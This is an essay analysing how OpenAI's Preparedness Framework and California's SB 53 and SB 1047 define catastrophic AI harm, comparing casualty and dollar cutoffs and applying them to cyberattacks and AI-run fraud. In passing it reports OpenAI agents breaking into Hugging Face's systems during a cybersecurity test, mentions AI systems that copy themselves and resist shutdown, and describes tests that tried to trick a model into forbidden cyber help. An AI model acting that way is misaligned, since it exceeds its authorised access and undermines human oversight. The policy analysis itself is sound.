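In cybersecurity, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by running an entire operation against a reasonably well-defended target or by automatically finding and exploiting useful software flaws. OpenAI fears that such a model would increase the volume of attacks that already happen. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems by itself, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target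 when a user gives it only a general goal. OpenAI fears that one person or a small group could use such a model to hack military or industrial systems.

Neither level includes a sum of money or a number of casualties. This matters most for High, because it would take a very large number of additional ordinary attacks to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If each successful attack cost its victims $5 million, a hypothetical but not unreasonable figure, it would take 40,000 more attacks to reach $200 billion. The framework doesn't include an estimate of how many extra attacks OpenAI expects from a High model, or give the period over which the company would add them up.

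The calculation also depends on whether separate attacks can be added together. The definition of severe harm doesn't settle this, but when OpenAI describes AI systems that copy themselves and resist shutdown elsewhere in version 2, it refers to illegal activities that "collectively" cause severe harm. That suggests the company is willing to count many acts as one harm, at least when one system commits them all.

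OpenAI's capability levels also leave out the probability of a disaster, because they describe only the model. Whether a capable model leads to a disaster depends on how many people want to cause one, how quickly defenders repair their systems, and whether the developer notices the misuse in time. OpenAI considers some of these factors later, when it assesses safeguards.

The translation is still defensible despite these omissions because, as Koessler and colleagues argue, companies can't yet estimate risk reliably enough to base decisions directly on it. It is less clear whether the severity cutoff much affects where companies set their capability thresholds.

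### Do the numbers affect the thresholds?

OpenAI's two frameworks allow a rough test of whether the company derived its capability thresholds from its severity cutoff. If it did, lowering the cutoff a hundredfold should also lower the thresholds, since a weaker model could presumably help cause a smaller disaster.

The Frontier Governance Framework sorts models into three tiers, with thresholds that barely differ from the older High and Critical levels. For cybersecurity, Tier 3 repeats the Critical level almost word for word. Tier 2 refers to the same removal of bottlenecks as High and adds that the help goes to small organisations. The biological and chemical tiers follow the older levels just as closely.

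Using one threshold for both cutoffs is easy to defend in biology. A model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen might contribute to 60 deaths or 6,000, depending on the pathogen and where the novice releases it, but the model's ability is the same in both cases.

The defence works less well for cyberattacks, where the size of the harm depends more on the attacker's skill and resources. OpenAI's lowest cyber tier includes models that give "material technical assistance" to active operations using known methods, and one of its examples is a coordinated campaign against several organisations. Such a campaign seems unlikely to cause $200 billion of damage. It could much more easily cause $1 billion, particularly if it hit a supplier that thousands of businesses depend on. If OpenAI had designed its tiers around $1 billion, it might have drawn a line somewhere inside Tier 1.

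Tier 2 also describes the ability to scale up the volume of existing cyberattacks, but the document's figures apply to a *single incident*. The extra attacks could therefore cost billions in total without any one of them coming near the cutoff.

The change from the beta to version 2 is also informative, because this time the monetary figure stayed still and the threshold moved. In 2023, a model reached the Critical cyber level through unknown flaws only if it could exploit them "across all software projects". In 2025 OpenAI reduced this to many hardened critical systems, which is a considerably easier test to meet. (The explanation beside the new threshold still refers to exploits "for all software", apparently left over from the old one.)

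The revised threshold is probably an improvement. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an early review of the beta, argued that the Critical levels seemed too high, given how much could go wrong if OpenAI had set them in the wrong place. OpenAI had called its levels speculative and expected to refine them. But the revision seems to reflect experts changing their minds about which abilities are alarming, rather than a calculation from the severity cutoff. The cutoff seems to serve as a rough reminder of the kind of disaster they have in mind.

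### "Sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI uses its definition of severe harm again at the end of the process, when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough. A model rated High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and a model rated Critical must also have them during development.

This standard sets a threshold for severity but not for probability. Two people could agree that a model might contribute to an attack costing $200 billion, and that safeguards have reduced the yearly chance of this to one in a thousand, and still disagree about whether that is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on version 2, calls the High standard "super vague" and finds it very unclear what level of assurance would meet the standard.

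OpenAI's decision about Astra has the same gap. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, but the company judged that its safeguards minimised the risk of severe harm enough for release. In a set of tests that tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, for instance, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI didn't estimate how likely severe harm still was with the safeguards in place, so outsiders can't tell how much the other 8.5% matters.

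The required level of protection can also change while the definition stays the same. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, told Goldman and Kahn that the race to the bottom was speeding up. OpenAI's conditions do restrain such a race, but the most important one depends on the company's own estimate of overall risk.

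### Did the incidents of summer 2026 change the definition?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A few weeks later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company couldn't rule out that Astra, which wasn't involved in the break-in, had reached the Critical level.

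In this situation, version 2 committed OpenAI to halting further development of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards and security controls that such a model needs. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also describes this commitment. In practice, OpenAI paused some work on Astra and allowed other work to continue under stricter controls. Whether that complied with the rule depends on whether those controls amounted to a Critical standard, which version 2 does not contain.

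OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August, eleven days after the warning about Astra, it had not yet done so. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to bring together its safeguards across training and deployment and better reflect what future models can do. The changes in the announcement concern monitoring, isolation of research computers and training models to behave as intended, and there is no new definition of severe harm. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* noted that much of the existing framework dates back to 2023.

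OpenAI then judged Astra by the April 2025 wording. It was still using the same levels on 5 November, when it gave another model the Critical rating, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's news page, *Safety*, lists a revised Model Spec (the company's rules for how its models should behave) and several other safety documents between 7 October and 9 November, but no new Preparedness Framework.

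OpenAI's requests to legislators have so far also centred on safeguards. *Pacing our model development* called for updates to SB 53 that would require developers to monitor frontier models during training and testing, and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development.

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes a more radical idea from the end of November, an OpenAI proposal for shared industry thresholds that developers could cross only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, because it considers this the closest available approximation to a model's general intelligence. Such a threshold would not require a threat model or a figure for deaths or dollars. Once a model became capable enough, its developer would have to show that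 it could monitor the model, whether the potential harm was a billion-dollar theft or something far worse.

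## How were the numbers chosen?

OpenAI has given only a general reason for its high severity cutoff. California's amounts are easier to trace, because legislators changed them from one published version of a bill to the next. The documents are good evidence of when each number changed, but they contain almost no reasons for the changes.

### From "mass casualties" to 100 people

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both of California's main bills on frontier AI. The legislature passed the first, SB 1047, in 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That term covered at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that committed crimes with little human oversight. It also covered "mass casualties" from either of those causes or from a chemical,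 biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

The bill didn't define "mass casualties". Emergency planners generally use the phrase for an incident with more victims than local services can treat, which might mean ten people in a rural county and several hundred in Los Angeles.

There seems to be no published explanation of the $500 million figure either. In July 2025 the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised SB 1047 at some length, including its compute threshold and penalties, but left out the $500 million. In his veto message, Newsom criticised the bill for singling out the largest and most expensive models and asked for rules based on evidence about where AI was heading, but he didn't dispute the figure.

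The 8 July 2025 text of Wiener's second bill, SB 53, set the limits at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. This gave the human limit a number and doubled the monetary limit.

SB 53 has a higher dollar cutoff than SB 1047 did, which is odd because a law that places lighter requirements on companies can reasonably cover more dangers. SB 1047 would have forbidden some releases and required safety testing, whereas SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish and report information. Wiener may have raised the cutoff as a concession after the veto of SB 1047. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that had registered opposition to that bill, and a higher cutoff would have made its successor look less threatening. This is a guess that nobody involved seems to have confirmed.

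New York's RAISE Act, which the state legislature had recently passed, used the same two amounts. One bill may have borrowed from the other, or both sponsors may have listened to the same advocates. Borrowing would explain why the numbers matched, but not why anyone first chose 100.

### From 100 people to 50

Only one exchange about the number seems to have reached the press. At a hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, told Wiener that they were both Jewish and believed every life was sacred, then said, "I don't know where you'd get a hundred?" She thought it seemed like a lot and suggested that they continue the conversation.

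Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, later told the San Francisco Public Press that officials had to make AI companies understand the consequences of large-scale safety events. "We had to pick a number," he said. The Public Press also asked Wiener's office why the bill was amended and who made individual edits, but a spokesperson said the office couldn't answer. Wiener said in September that he couldn't recall many of the details.

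Mebust's answer has some merit. Many legal limits are partly arbitrary, because a law needs a line somewhere and no fact determines exactly where. Nobody can show that 18 is a better voting age than 18 and a half. But people can usually explain why a limit belongs in a general range, and Mebust's answer doesn't do that, since it would justify a cutoff of 20 people or 500 just as well.

Legislative documents show that the cutoff was lowered from 100 to 50 in July, although the San Francisco Public Press reported that it stood at 100 until an amendment of 5 September. On 16 July, the privacy committee's staff published a marked-up text of the bill that replaced 100 with 50. Wiener accepted the committee's amendments at the start of his remarks at that day's hearing, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The committee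 passed the bill as amended the same day, and the Assembly amended the text on 17 July, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. A staff analysis of the 2 September version also gives the cutoff as 50.

So the number fell from 100 to 50 about seven weeks earlier than the newspaper reported, which points to a different cause. In July, a committee whose chair openly doubted the 100 made the change. The newspaper doesn't date her question about the number, but she probably asked it before the committee settled on 50, and it is the best available clue to why the number fell. In early September, the change would have been a surprising win for the bill's supporters, because Wiener's office was then negotiating with the governor's office, technology companies and others, and most of the resulting changes weakened the bill.

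Even then, the committee didn't explain the cut from 100 to 50, which appears only in the marked-up text. Its staff did give reasons for other amendments, such as the new revenue threshold for large developers, faster reporting of imminent dangers, and audits. Wiener's opening statement at the hearing mentioned the bill's computing and revenue thresholds, but neither amount in the definition of catastrophic risk. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin complained that members had about a week to digest the material, including a 53-page analysis.

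The final law has a lower number but is narrower in some other respects. The July text counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but by 5 September legislators had cut this to a single incident. They had also limited the cyberattack pathway, which had covered a model that merely assisted in an attack, to what a model does without meaningful human oversight.

The railway attack that a gang directed by hand, in the version where one collision kills 60 people, counted under only one of these texts. On 8 July it fell short because the cutoff was 100. On 17 July it counted because the cutoff had been halved. By 5 September it no longer counted because humans were directing the model. The casualty cutoff alone therefore doesn't show how protective California's definition was.

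### The reasons that legislators did give

The committee's staff did defend one part of the definition, the list of pathways, relying on advice from an expert working group that Newsom set up after his veto. The group recommended that policymakers focus on "marginal risk", the danger a new AI model adds beyond what people could already do with earlier technology such as search engines.

In its July analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection applied this test to each pathway. A search engine might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine that information and guide the person through making a new pathogen. A large cyberattack once required a skilled computer scientist, but a model can write the malicious code and find the weaknesses to attack. The staff concluded that each listed ability would have required expert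 knowledge before frontier models.

Marginal risk is a decent argument for the choice of pathways, but it has no bearing on the amounts in the severity cutoffs, because it concerns how much difference the model makes rather than how bad the result is. If a model guides a novice through making a new pathogen, it adds just as much to what the novice could do whether 20 people die or 200.

Only one sentence in the July analysis discusses the amounts themselves, calling them a "high threshold" that captures only the most dire situations. It describes the effect of a high number but doesn't explain why these amounts were chosen. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dropped the sentence when staff revised the passage in September, but kept the argument about pathways.

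Other numbers in the bill have a clearer origin. Staff noted that Anthropic had recently mentioned the $100 million revenue threshold in its proposal for transparency rules. They compared the computing threshold of $10^{26}$ operations with the EU's, which is a tenth as large, and with the one in SB 1047. These comparisons let a reader check where each threshold came from, but they don't prove that the thresholds are right.

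The bill's opponents didn't press for reasons either. The California Chamber of Commerce asked legislators to simplify and narrow the definition of catastrophic risk. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called the definition vague and said it lacked objective thresholds. In a letter quoted by staff in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September materials, the group also called a $100 million threshold for computing costs "arbitrary", although the bill by then used revenue instead. It made no such complaint in the letter about the 50 people or the $1 billion. Companies had an obvious interest in the thresholds that decided whether the law would apply to them, and perhaps less interest in whether a disaster had to involve 50 victims or 100.

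### Do the two limits agree?

No reasons are given for the cutoffs, but we can still check whether those for human harm and monetary loss are consistent with each other. If both are meant to mark the point where a disaster becomes catastrophic, they should describe roughly equally severe disasters.

In SB 53's early July text, dividing the monetary limit of $1 billion by the casualty limit of 100 people gives $10 million a person. The committee then halved the casualty limit to 50 and left the monetary limit alone, which raised the figure to $20 million in the final law. It seems unlikely that anyone intended this, since anyone treating the two limits as a pair would have had to decide whether to lower both.

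(The San Francisco Public Press did a different division. It spread the law's maximum fine of $1 million over 50 deaths and got $20,000 a life. But the fine doesn't punish deaths, so it isn't a price for them.)

A natural comparison is the value of a statistical life, the sum a government uses for one prevented death when it weighs costs against benefits. The US Department of Transportation uses $13.7 million in 2024 prices, and other federal agencies use somewhat different figures. Economists estimate these values from what people give up to avoid small risks of death, often by comparing wages in safer and riskier jobs. If each of 100,000 workers would accept $137 less a year to lower their own chance of dying that year by 1 in 100,000, they would together give up $13.7 million to prevent one expected death.

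At that value, $1 billion is equivalent to about 73 deaths, which falls between the old limit for deaths and the new one. Under the early July text, $1.1 billion of property damage would have been catastrophic, but 90 deaths, worth about $1.2 billion on the government's scale, would not. The amendment reversed that imbalance. Under the final law, 51 deaths are enough, and their value is about $700 million. It seems better to me to set the lower bar for deaths, though either version is within a factor of about 1.5 of the government's figure.

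OpenAI's limits are further apart. The lowest numbers that fit its wording, $200 billion and 2,000 people, imply a value of $100 million per person, about seven times the Department of Transportation's figure. Other readings give values from about $20 million (nearly 10,000 people and $200 billion) to about $500 million (2,000 people and nearly $1 trillion), all above the department's figure. Part of the gap may be justified, because OpenAI counts all economic damage, and a disaster's wider economic cost can be much larger than the value of the property it destroys. Still, a purely economic disaster has to be much worse than a deadly one to meet OpenAI's definition.

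| Text | People | Money | Implied price per person | Deaths equal to the monetary limit, at $13.7 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | "Mass casualties", undefined | At least $500 million | Can't be calculated | About 36 |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | $10 million | About 73 |
| SB 53, from 17 July 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | $20 million | About 73 |
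| OpenAI, April 2025, lowest reading | 2,000 | $200 billion | $100 million | About 14,600 |

This comparison treats every casualty as a death, but both definitions also count badly injured survivors. The Department of Transportation values a "serious" injury, the third of six levels on its scale, at 10.5% of a death, or about $1.4 million. Fifty-one such injuries would come to roughly $73 million, so SB 53's monetary limit is nearly 14 times the value of its human limit when everyone survives. A legislator could defend this gap by arguing that a law about catastrophes should give much more weight to maimed people than to wrecked buildings, which owners can rebuild. But the gap does mean that $20 million a person isn't a settled exchange rate that the legislature worked out.

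A more basic objection is that economists designed the value of a statistical life for small risks spread over many people, so it may be a poor guide to how a society should regard 50 deaths in one afternoon. I think that's right, and the figure can't show whether 50 is the correct cutoff. But it can show when two limits are wildly out of line with each other. California's limits are not wildly out of line, though this is probably more luck than intention.

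### Just short of both limits

A separate problem is that the earlier example of an attack with 45 deaths and $900 million of damage meets neither limit. At the Department of Transportation's value, the deaths come to about $617 million, so the combined loss is about $1.5 billion. An attack that killed 51 people and damaged nothing would count, even though its loss would be less than half as large.

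A legislature could close this gap by measuring each kind of harm as a share of its limit and adding the shares. If $c$ is the number of people killed or seriously injured and $d$ is the damage in dollars, an incident would be catastrophic when

$$\frac{c}{50} + \frac{d}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} > 1$$

The attack with 45 deaths and $900 million of damage scores 0.9 for each kind of harm, or 1.8 in total, well above 1. The largest incident that the present rule excludes has exactly 50 casualties and exactly $1 billion of damage, and it scores 2. So the "or" can exclude a disaster up to twice as large, on the law's own scale, as the smallest one that counts. This flaw is real but limited, while the other parts of the definition can exclude a disaster of any size.

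The formula has its own drawbacks. It would write an exchange rate of $20 million a person into the statute, and I suspect few legislators would want to defend that. It would also make more incidents depend on both the casualty count and the property damage. At present, once investigators have confirmed 51 serious casualties, they don't need to settle the value of the property. With the formula, a dispute over $100 million of damage could decide whether an attack with 45 casualties counts.

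OpenAI's definition has the same gap at a larger scale. Even on the lowest reading of its limits, an attack could kill 1,900 people and cost $190 billion without meeting either one.

### Tokyo and the anthrax letters

Two real attacks, neither involving AI, give a better sense of these amounts. We can suppose that a frontier model had given the attackers expert-level help in each case, so that only the size of the harm is in question.

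On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on five subway trains in Tokyo. By the usual count, they killed 13 people. About 50 people were severely injured, including some of those who died, and nearly 1,000 had temporary vision problems. More than 5,000 went to hospital.

The 13 deaths are only about a quarter of SB 53's limit of 50 people killed or seriously injured. Adding the severe injuries brings the total to somewhere between 50 and the low 60s, very close to the limit. Before the committee's unexplained amendment, the early July text set the limit at 100, so the attack would have counted only if many of the eye injuries were "serious".

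The undefined word "serious" matters more than the amendment, which changed the limit by a factor of two. Depending on which injuries qualify, the casualty figure for the Tokyo attack could be about 50 or more than 1,000, a difference of at least twentyfold. The attack did little lasting damage to property, so it wouldn't qualify under the $1 billion limit. It would also fall far short of OpenAI's definition because only a small fraction of the thousands of people who sought treatment had grave injuries.

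In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five of them died. Half of the cases were the milder skin form of the disease, but even if every illness counts as a serious injury, the total is less than half of SB 53's limit.

Whether the anthrax letters would meet the monetary limit depends on which costs count. Ketra Schmitt and Nicholas Zacchia, in *Total Decontamination Cost of the Anthrax Letter Attacks* (2012), estimated that cleaning the contaminated buildings cost about $320 million. The FBI has put the total damage above $1 billion. Decontamination is fairly easy to describe as property damage, but much of the rest, such as disruption to the mail, is harder to describe that way.

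The single-incident rule is also hard to apply here, because the sender posted the letters in two batches about three weeks apart. The July wording, which included the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct", would clearly have counted both batches together. Under the final wording, a developer could argue that they were two incidents with separate victims and cleanup costs.

The cutoff might exclude the anthrax letters, but that doesn't necessarily make it too high, because most of SB 53's duties depend on the harm that a model *could* contribute to. Both the sarin attack and the anthrax letters could have been much worse. Aum's members used impure sarin and released it by piercing plastic bags with umbrella tips. The anthrax sender put the spores in envelopes, some with notes advising the reader to take penicillin. A developer whose model could give expert help with either weapon would have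 to consider more capable and more ruthless users, and would have trouble arguing that none of them could harm more than 50 people. For these weapons, the exact number therefore probably matters less for assessing risk than for classifying past attacks.

### A fixed number of dollars

Without an adjustment for inflation, SB 53's monetary limit will slowly become easier to reach, while the casualty limit stays the same. American prices have risen by roughly 80% since 2001. The anthrax clean-up cost $320 million, about a third of the limit, but would cost about $580 million today, more than half of it.

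The working group advised legislators to make sure that thresholds could change as technology and society did. It was discussing the thresholds that decide which models a law covers, and legislators limited the yearly review to those. Inflation will also reduce the real value of the severity cutoff. If prices rise 3% a year and California's cutoff stays at $1 billion, its real value will halve in about 23 years, to roughly the $500 million in the bill that Newsom vetoed.

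## What happens to fraud losses that are large only in total?

People reported $20.877 billion of losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, 26% more than the year before and about twenty times California's $1 billion cutoff. The 1,008,597 complaints had an average loss of $20,699, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Fraud made up about 85% of the money. Investment fraud, the costliest kind, accounted for $8.6 billion, or about $118,500 per complaint. At that average, it would take more than 8,000 complaints to reach $1 billion.

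Fraud is the hard case for a severity cutoff because it seems to meet every requirement except the limit on which losses can be added together. It does enormous harm each year, criminals already use AI to commit it, and SB 53 lists "theft, including theft by false pretense" among the crimes that count. But the act requires more than $1 billion of loss from a single incident.

### How much of the loss involves AI?

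The FBI first recorded AI separately in its 2025 figures. It sorts each complaint by type of crime and can then add a "descriptor", a label that can be used with different types of crime. It applied the "AI Related" descriptor to 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million, about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. Investment scams account for $632 million of these losses. Fake emails from bosses and suppliers, the crime people often associate with cloned voices, account for only $30 million.

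Even if California added up a year of recorded AI-related losses from every gang and every kind of crime, the total of $893 million would be about $107 million below its cutoff. This comparison is uncertain, though, because the total depends on what victims noticed and chose to mention.

The FBI thinks many victims don't realise how far AI was involved, and points to the gap between $632 million of AI-related investment losses and more than $8 billion of investment losses overall. This is plausible, but the gap is weak evidence for it, because the figures would look the same if most scammers still wrote their own messages. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million a floor, which may also be too confident. The FBI describes these as complaints "reporting AI-related information", a phrase broad enough to include someone who bought shares in a nonexistent AI trading program from a swindler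 who used no AI.

The label also omits most of the information needed to apply SB 53. It doesn't identify the model, and a cheap voice-cloning tool is unlikely to be a frontier model. It also doesn't distinguish a scam that a model ran from one in which a model only corrected a human's spelling.

Many victims never report their losses. Fortune's *What a fool I was* (2026), an investigation by the Associated Press and Frontline, describes a man who lost $800,000 of his retirement savings and was too ashamed to tell most of his family. It gives estimates of scam losses above $500 billion a year, while TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) gives a much lower figure for online fraud in the United States. If AI's recorded share of 4.3% held for the whole $150 billion, AI-related losses would be around $6.4 billion. Nobody knows whether it does, but even modest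 under-reporting would mean that AI-related losses exceed $1 billion a year.

### How the unit of counting shrank

California's legislators started with a much looser rule. The first text of SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required damage to come from "a single incident or multiple related incidents" only for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The separate clause on crimes that a model committed autonomously had no such requirement.

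The version that reached the governor kept this structure. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the infrastructure clause covers a "cyberattack or series of cyberattacks". The crimes clause covers damage from a model that acts with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and it expressly includes property loss. (Unlike SB 53, the bill would also have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation every year.)

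Summaries tended to blur the two clauses. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, described critical harm as mass casualties or "$500 million in damages from related incidents". That is fair shorthand for the infrastructure clause, but it understates how much fraud the bill covered, because the crimes clause didn't require thefts to be related, only to result from a model's conduct.

SB 53 introduced a unit for counting every kind of harm, but in the July 2025 text that unit could still be a whole "scheme, or course of conduct". The word "scheme" suits fraud, where one plan commonly has many victims. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the same text counted damage to "rights in money or property" and covered theft by deception if the model acted "with limited human intervention".

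By 5 September the text covered only a single incident, and legislators had replaced "limited human intervention" with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists "narrowing and refining various definitions" among the concessions to opponents, but gives no separate reason for the limit to a single incident. It is unclear whether anyone had fraud in mind. A company worried about open-ended duties might have asked for the cut, or a drafter might have wanted a shorter sentence.

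### One campaign under three wordings

Suppose a frontier model poses as an investment adviser, chats with people for weeks to win their trust, and persuades them to send money to a fake trading platform. Over eight months it takes $20,000 from each of 60,000 people, or $1.2 billion in all. The loss per person is close to the average in the FBI's figures. The number of victims is also realistic, since the FBI received 61,559 complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, with much larger losses per person.

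In the first version of the campaign, a human operator directs the model. She picks the targets, approves the scripts and takes over whenever a victim hesitates.

SB 1047 would probably not have counted this campaign, because the model wasn't acting with limited oversight. A prosecutor might have tried the bill's catch-all for "other grave harms to public safety and security", though stolen savings don't fit it well. Under the July text of SB 53, the campaign meets the requirement on unit because it is plainly one scheme, but the operator's close involvement is again more than "limited" intervention. The July text also covered a model that merely assisted in a cyberattack, so the campaign might still have counted if the gang had also used the model to break into victims' email accounts. The enacted text doesn't cover such assistance, and the campaign fails it on pathway and probably on unit.

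Now suppose the operator starts the model, gives it an account to collect the money, and doesn't check on it until the end. SB 1047 would have counted the campaign, because the losses are more than twice its $500 million threshold. The July version of SB 53 would have counted it too. The enacted text's pathway requirement is now met, because the model commits theft by false pretense without meaningful human supervision. Whether the campaign counts then depends on whether 60,000 thefts over eight months can be a single incident.

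A lawyer for the victims could make a decent argument that the campaign was a single incident. The act doesn't define "incident", and the text in AGORA reads "a single incident involving a frontier model" that is "engaging in conduct" of the listed kinds. Conduct can last for months, and here one command started the whole campaign. But legislators deleted wording that clearly covered this campaign, and courts often treat such a deletion as a sign that the legislature didn't want the broader meaning. The ordinary meaning of "incident" also supports the narrower reading.

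| Wording | Operator directs the model | Model runs unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Probably excluded, on pathway | Counts |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Probably excluded, on pathway, unless the model also helped in a cyberattack | Counts, as one scheme |
| SB 53, as enacted | Excluded, on pathway and probably on unit | Probably excluded, on unit |

The number of victims doesn't determine whether the losses exceed the cutoff. If an unsupervised model broke into one bank on one night and took the same $20,000 from each of the same 60,000 people, few would deny that this was a single incident, and it would exceed the cutoff. The victims would be no worse off than in the slow campaign, and might well be better off, since a bank is more likely to reimburse customers after a break-in than after payments they approved themselves.

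The operator's role is also odd, because her supervision makes the crime no less harmful and a developer has little control over how closely criminals watch its model. In a pre-release assessment, this matters less than it seems, because the developer has to consider what could foreseeably happen. If the model can run the campaign alone, the developer can't avoid the pathway by predicting that most gangs will supervise it. The developer could avoid the pathway more reliably through the single-incident rule.

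The unsupervised campaign could also have counted under New York's RAISE Act as first passed, before the 2026 amendment. Under SB 3444, a pending liability bill in Illinois, a developer that met the bill's conditions could add up the 60,000 losses to defeat the victims' claims.

### A deepfake call and a stolen fortune

Two real cases show how the other parts of the definition work on fraud and theft.

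In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, joined a video call with deepfakes (AI-generated imitations) of the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. Deceived by them, the employee made 15 transfers worth about $25 million. This is among the largest known deepfake frauds. The transfers arguably count as a single incident, since one deception produced them all, but their total is only a fortieth of California's $1 billion cutoff. The fraud would also not meet the pathway requirement, because people planned and ran it, and software that imitates faces and voices needn't be a frontier model.

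The theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, was sixty times larger. In February 2025 hackers took about $1.5 billion of its ether in essentially one transaction, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. The theft meets the tests for amount and unit but fails the test for pathway because human hackers directed it. There is also no public evidence that a frontier model materially contributed.

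If a model had robbed Bybit by itself, the theft would therefore count as the kind of catastrophe SB 53 addresses. Bybit said it covered the loss, so its customers kept their money. The 60,000 victims in the hypothetical campaign would have no exchange to cover their losses.

### What developers do about fraud

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid fraud in their usage rules, look for accounts that break those rules and close them, and publish reports on some of the cases. They do this work outside their frameworks for catastrophic risk.

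The misuse reports measure activity much more than harm. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, a count that includes influence operations and hacking as well as scams. It also estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to run them. This estimate is encouraging, but it compares numbers of uses, not sums of money. Someone who checks a suspicious text message may save nothing if they would have deleted it anyway, while one successful scam conversation can cost a victim $20,000.

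Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 described a chatbot for romance scammers that had more than 10,000 monthly users and used Anthropic's model Claude to write emotionally convincing messages. In another case, a criminal used Claude to extort at least 17 organisations, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Again, these figures are for users, targets and demands, and neither company's report gives a total for what victims lost to fraud that its models assisted.

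Neither company seems to have a loss figure that triggers action. In one respect this makes their rules stricter than any severity cutoff, because an account that tries to steal $200 breaks them just as one that tries to steal $2 million does. But it also means that growing total losses don't require a stronger response. If OpenAI learned that losses from scams run through one of its models had passed $1 billion, its published policies would not oblige it to delay the next release or add a particular safeguard, though they would for a model with High cyber capability.

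The totals are missing partly because developers see the conversations, banks see the payments, and the two rarely have reason to share information. A developer may not know whether a scam succeeded or how much money was lost. Closing accounts is also an imperfect remedy. In Newsmax's *AI Helped Fuel $21 Billion in Cybercrime Losses in 2025* (2026), Scott Augenbaum, a retired FBI agent, said that OpenAI's closure of accounts in China used for scams was a good move but "kind of a game of whack-a-mole".

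### Should the losses be added up?

Supporters of the single-incident rule can point out that fraud is already a crime and that police pursue it. In 2025, joint operations between the FBI and Indian authorities led to about 175 arrests. The FBI also warned 3,780 people that they were being targeted in a cryptocurrency scam, which 78% of them hadn't known, and it estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million. More recently, a federal strike force restrained over $700 million in stolen cryptocurrency, according to WMAR's *You’re on a hit list*.

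On its own, this argument would also exclude murder, extortion and releasing nerve gas from SB 53, because they are crimes too. Yet the act requires developers to assess whether their models could contribute to them. Criminal law punishes the gang, often years later and only if the authorities can reach it, whereas the act concerns what the developer should have found out beforehand.

Lost money, unlike lost lives, can also sometimes be recovered. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team tried to stop $1.16 billion of attempted theft and froze $679 million (58%) of it. But those attempts covered only 3,900 incidents, fewer than one in 250 of the year's complaints, and averaged nearly $300,000 each. The frozen money equals about 3% of all reported losses. Fraud also causes harm beyond the lost money. While warning people about cryptocurrency scams, the FBI referred 38 victims to a specialist for suicide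 intervention.

The argument from many causes is harder to answer. A scam depends on stolen contact lists, phone networks, social media accounts and someone to launder the proceeds. According to the FBI, much cryptocurrency fraud also comes from compounds in Southeast Asia where criminals force trafficked people to do the work. A model may make all this somewhat more efficient. If it raised the takings of a $20 billion industry by 6%, the extra loss would be $1.2 billion, but no investigator could identify which victims accounted for the increase, and it would be unclear whether the model "materially contributed" to any particular theft. If a law counted every loss in which a product played some part, any popular chatbot might reach the cutoff within a year, as might email. A category that broad wouldn't help a developer decide which dangers to look at first.

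Sometimes, though, one model is the common cause. In the unsupervised campaign, the same system wrote to all 60,000 people because of the same failure in its safeguards. A bank sees only one customer sending $20,000, and a police department sees only one complaint. The FBI notes that AI lets scammers produce thousands of conversations that look different to each target, which makes the connection even harder to see from outside. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, only the developer is in a position to notice all the conversations and stop them together. If anyone can download the model, nobody is in that position, so the assessment before release is the main chance to prevent the harm.

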